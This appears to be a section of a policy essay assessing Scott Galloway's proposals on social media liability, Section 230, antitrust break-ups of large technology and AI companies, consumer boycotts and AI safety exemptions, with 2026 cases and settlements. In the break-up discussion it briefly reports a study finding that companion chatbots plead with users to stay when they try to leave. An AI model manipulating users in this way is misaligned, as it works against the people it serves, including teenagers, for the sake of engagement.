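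Plaintiffs won two jury verdicts in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child exploitation on its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month and restrict its AI chatbots.

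Thousands of similar cases were pending in federal court. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from being sued at all, which would have let it appeal before any trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected that argument. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, so a company whose Section 230 defence is rejected must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing.

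EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, acknowledges in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court avoided deciding whether Section 230 protects features such as infinite scroll. The trial judge had already found that Section 230 barred some of the claims and called it "a fairly significant limitation" on them.

The states' trial opened in Oakland nine days after the ruling, and Meta settled a week into it. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that Meta would pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, set default time limits for young users and disable features such as "like" counts. The deal needed court approval and did not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

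The plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the product instead of the posts. But Meta and YouTube said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and an appeals court could decide that Section 230 covers some of those design choices.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

Galloway judges penalties by what he calls the "algebra of deterrence". Suppose a company gains *G* from misconduct, and has a chance *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *S*. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money if *p* × *S* is greater than *G*.

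The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine in 2019 equalled about 7% of Facebook's $70.7 billion revenue that year, or 26 days of sales. A company certain of being caught would still profit from misconduct worth more than $5 billion. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the fine would deter only misconduct worth less than $1.25 billion. The extra zero that Galloway wanted would make the fine $50 billion and raise that limit to $12.5 billion.

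This shows that Facebook could afford the fine, but not that its misconduct was profitable. That depends on how much extra profit Facebook made by violating users' privacy, which is unknown. It would have earned most of its revenue anyway.

The 2026 settlement looks much larger than the 2019 fine, but Meta has grown and has ten years to pay. If it pays the full $18 billion in equal yearly instalments, they are worth about $14 billion today at a 5% discount rate. That is 7% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion, the same share as the 2019 fine. Cobb (2026), in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, asked whether the deal was a wake-up call or a cost of doing business, and on the cash alone it looks like the latter.

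Meta also had to consider what it might have lost at trial. According to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026), Meta put the states' demands at more than $1.4 trillion. Meta had an interest in making the demands look absurd, but even a 2% chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $28 billion. A company has less to fear from a fine with a known ceiling. The changes to Instagram may cost Meta more than the payments do, because teenagers who spend less time on the app see fewer advertisements.

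Galloway concluded from the algebra in 2021 that nothing would change until someone was arrested and charged. Meta has since agreed to change its products, although no one was arrested. Federal prosecutors would need evidence of a crime to bring charges, but they would not need a reform of Section 230, which has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions.

The algebra works badly when applied to a company like Character.AI, because *S* cannot exceed what the company owns. A start-up with little money and a dangerous product risks only its investors' stake, however large the verdict. This supports the argument of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that liability cannot replace regulation. Compulsory insurance, which Galloway's essays on liability do not propose, would help because an insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to inspect the product.

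### The cost to small sites

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, thinks the people celebrating these cases will regret it. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he argues that Section 230's main benefit is that it ends weak lawsuits before they get expensive. The Los Angeles trial lasted six weeks and the New Mexico trial nearly seven. Meta can afford that, but a forum for people with a chronic illness cannot, even if it would have won, so its owner would delete anything risky or close the site.

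Masnick also rejects the distinction between design and content. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll and notifications in which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, he argues, so the content must cause the harm. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reverses the experiment. If the posts about self-harm and eating disorders remained, but users had to tap for each new one and had no autoplay or notifications, fewer people would probably come to harm. This reply is persuasive for features that work the same way whatever the posts contain, such as a notification after midnight. It is less persuasive for the personalized feed that Galloway most wants to expose to liability, because choosing which dieting video comes next is a choice about content.

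Masnick overstated the effect of the August ruling when he wrote in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the court had removed the law's most valuable feature. A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, and can still give a company permission to appeal early. The court denied only an automatic right to an early appeal, which it had never squarely recognized and which another appeals court had rejected in 2016. But a small site whose judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case may now have to pay for a trial or settle. Cope (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of services "big and small" in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

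Masnick also expects companies to put less in writing, because lawyers in both March trials used internal documents in which Meta's employees had raised safety concerns. His warning applies directly to AI companies. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed the claim that Google knew the product was defective, partly because Google employees had worried that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. An AI company's lawyers might well conclude that safety research is a liability. Carmakers face the same risk but still run crash tests, partly because regulators require some of them and a jury may treat a failure to test as negligence.

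The bill Galloway favoured in 2021 would have protected small sites more than the courts have, because it exempted services with five million or fewer monthly visitors. The design argument that succeeded in court in 2026 can be used against a site of any size.

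## Breaking up the largest technology companies

Galloway has long wanted to make the largest technology companies smaller. His book *The Four* (2017) described how Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google came to dominate their markets. In *Esquire* the next year, he called for the government to break them up.

In *Facebook … What To Do?* Galloway described Google's and Facebook's advertising business as a tax on smaller firms. He argued that every business has to advertise with them but gains no advantage, because its rivals do too. He claimed, without giving a source, that 40% of the venture capital invested in start-ups ends up with the two companies. Businesses may buy the advertisements because they work, so heavy spending doesn't prove that the price is too high.

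He extended the argument to AI in May 2024, when he told Tech.eu that OpenAI "should be called Microsoft AI" because Microsoft controlled it. He added that large technology companies had also invested heavily in Anthropic and Perplexity. He wanted the large technology companies broken up but did not say which parts to separate. He was still worried about concentration in early 2026, when he told The Daily Beast that ten companies made up 40% of the S&P 500 stock index.

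Galloway also expects break-ups to benefit shareholders, and he hopes Amazon will be broken up partly because he owns its shares. He cites AT&T, saying its seven regional companies became worth more than the original within about 11 years. Much of that gain might have come without the break-up, because the American stock market roughly tripled over the same period.

### What a break-up would achieve

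Galloway's case combines an economic claim, a political one and a claim about children's safety.

The economic claim that concentration raises prices and keeps out new firms has good support in advertising and search. Websites use a Google program called DFP to manage their advertising space, and Google's exchange, AdX, to sell it. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together, so that publishers who needed AdX had to take DFP as well. The search case involved payments that few start-ups could match. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

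The evidence on chatbot prices is weaker. A basic ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month when OpenAI launched it in 2023, and Galloway still used that price in 2026.

The political argument for a break-up is that large companies can buy protection from regulation. Galloway told CNN that Amazon has more full-time lobbyists in Washington than there are senators. A break-up could weaken the incentive to lobby. If blocking a law would save an industry $1 billion, a company with 60% of the market has up to $600 million at stake, while one with 10% has only $100 million and may hope its rivals will pay for the lobbying. But smaller companies can share the cost through a trade association, as banks do, so a break-up would probably reduce the industry's influence without ending it.

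The safety claim is the weakest. Character.AI, the company Galloway criticizes most over companions, was a start-up. The Harvard study of chatbots' replies to goodbyes also found manipulation mainly in apps from small companies, which face plenty of competition. A company that stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay risks losing them to a rival whose chatbot still pleads, whereas a monopolist would lose only the users who gave up companion chatbots altogether.

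After TikTok became popular, Instagram and Facebook filled their feeds with recommended videos from strangers. By 2026, friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to a Meta court filing reported in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Competition gave teenagers more of the personalized feed that Galloway considers most dangerous, and selling Instagram to a new owner would not remove it.

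Galloway addressed this in 2021, arguing that competition would make room for platforms that sell trust and security instead of rage and fear. The Harvard study provides some evidence for this, since one of its six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, never used the manipulative tactics. But a safer product wins customers only if the person choosing can recognize it and wants it. A parent might pay more for a chatbot that lets a child leave, but teenagers often choose for themselves, and parents can rarely see how the chatbot behaves.

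Competition could improve safety if parents chose which services their children used and had reliable independent tests to guide them. Otherwise, a break-up needs to come with rules that every company must follow. A break-up could also weaken the lawsuits Galloway favours, since smaller companies have less money to pay damages.

### Who controls the AI companies

Galloway exaggerated when he said that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied computing power, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft. Altman returned within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, so Microsoft had great influence.

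OpenAI has since become more independent. A reorganization in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has similar arrangements with several large companies. Amazon has invested billions in it and supplies it with computing, and Google invests in it, supplies it with chips and competes with it directly. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

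By late 2026, the market for AI models was more competitive than Galloway's 2024 description implied, with OpenAI and Anthropic competing against Google. But a few giant companies still supplied most of the money and computing power behind the models, which supports his broader worry.

Two articles on ProMarket's *Big Tech* page explain how that dependence can reinforce itself. Hera Hyeonseo Lee warns of a bubble and points to an accounting rule from 2016. When a large company invests in an AI start-up and the start-up's valuation rises, the investor's own value rises too, and it can invest again. Amazon, for example, reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer argue that Google built its lead in AI with cash, computing power and data from its illegal search monopoly.

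Splitting up OpenAI or Anthropic would do little about this. A government could force the cloud companies to sell their stakes, but the start-ups would then need other investors willing to spend tens of billions of dollars. Requiring cloud companies to supply rival AI developers on equal terms might achieve more at a lower cost.

### The cases against Google and Meta

American courts have refused every break-up the government has sought in its recent cases against the largest technology companies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record at 0–3, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

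| Case | Finding | Break-up sought | Result | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused in September 2025; Google must share some data | Both sides are appealing |
| Google advertising technology | Illegal monopolies, April 2025 | Sale of AdX and DFP | Refused in September 2026; six years of conduct rules | Google is appealing |
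| Meta | No current monopoly, November 2025 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Case dismissed | The Federal Trade Commission is appealing |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta also refused to ban Google's payments for default placement. He cited the harm to partners such as Apple and the competition Google faced from AI. In their appeal, the states argue that Google can still use its past illegal gains to buy future default placement, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the verdict itself. Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

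In the advertising case, Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she also faulted the government for not securing a buyer. Potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which seems reasonable. Brinkema instead ordered Google to connect its tools to those of competitors and to stop favouring its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", but Montoya points out that most of the measures were uncontroversial and that the government had wanted them to last 15 years.

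Investors don't seem to have been worried. ABC News reported that shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, had risen 45% in the year after Mehta's ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. Enthusiasm for AI explains some of that rise.

AI has made break-ups harder to win in court. Judges Mehta and Brinkema both thought it might weaken Google, while Galloway thinks it gives the largest technology companies more power. ChatGPT does compete with search, as Mehta believed, but Google can pay for its own AI out of advertising profits that OpenAI doesn't have.

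The Meta case failed for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission said Meta monopolized "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta was not a monopoly, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the commission was still trying to revive the case.

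Europe could still order a sale. The European Commission has taken the view that only selling part of Google's advertising business would fix the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). But Galloway said in 2024 that governments struggle to break up a company based in another country.

He also said at the time that scrutiny often creates more value than a break-up. His example was Microsoft, which escaped a break-up in 2001 but, he believes, became cautious enough for Google to emerge. That case was mainly about web browsers, so its effect on search is a guess. If he is right, the Google cases may help new AI companies even without a sale.

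### Pressure through customers

On 31 January 2026 Galloway launched "Resist and Unsubscribe", a month-long campaign urging customers to cancel subscriptions to technology and AI companies. His reasoning, given in The Prof G Pod's *No Mercy / No Malice* (2026), was that the Trump administration responds more to falling markets than to protesters, Congress or the Supreme Court. The boycott was a protest against the administration and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, not a campaign for break-ups or child safety. He chose technology companies because he thought their leaders were enabling Trump and their share prices depended on subscription growth.

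Galloway calculated that each cancelled ChatGPT subscription would reduce OpenAI's market value by about $10,000. A subscriber pays $240 a year, and he said investors valued the company at 40 times its revenue, so the loss is $240 × 40 = $9,600.

This assumes that the multiple stays at 40. Investors pay that much because they expect many more customers, and one person leaving hardly changes that expectation. If they saw the boycott as a one-month protest, the cost could be close to the $20 that each subscriber withheld. If they saw it as the start of a decline, the multiple would fall and the loss could exceed $10,000 per subscriber. OpenAI was also a private company in February 2026, so it had no public share price.

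Galloway expected the campaign to reduce the companies' combined market value by $250 million. According to Fortune (2026), he assumed that 5% of visitors to the campaign's websites would cancel an average of two subscriptions each. With the million visitors he reported to CNN, that makes 100,000 cancellations, or an average of $2,500 in lost market value per cancellation. If the estimate is right, the total loss is about 0.006% of Alphabet's $4.11 trillion value in September.

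The campaign's measured results are about publicity. The Prof G Pod reported that National Public Radio alone sent more than 28,000 people to the campaign site, but that figure does not show how many people cancelled or whether any share price fell as a result.

Galloway compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott, in which Black residents of the Alabama city refused to ride segregated buses. He told CNN that the city desegregated its buses after losing $2 million. But the boycott lasted more than a year and ended after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the segregation was unconstitutional.

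His advice also conflicts with his view of how AI companies should make money. In 2024 he praised AI subscriptions because a company that charges $10 a month can focus on giving the right answer instead of holding the user's attention. In 2026 he urged people to switch to free versions of AI. If many people switched permanently, companies would have more reason to rely on advertising, which he calls the internet's original sin.

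### Antitrust exemptions for safety agreements

Separately from Galloway's proposals, Washington began debating in September 2026 whether antitrust law prevents AI companies from making their products safer. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to attach one to the annual defence bill.

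American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A promise among AI companies to delay more powerful models could look like one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. Yet a company that slows down alone is in the same position as Ford in Galloway's mercury example.

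Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

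Two Republican senators also rejected the exemption on 15 September, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley was pressing that day for a vote on an AI bill he had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal.

A broad antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Sharing safety test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a product.

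The break-up Galloway proposes would create more competitors, which would make a voluntary safety agreement harder to reach and enforce. The binding government rules he wants would avoid this problem. Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to obey the same law, because they aren't making an agreement with one another, and a law can cover twenty developers as easily as four.
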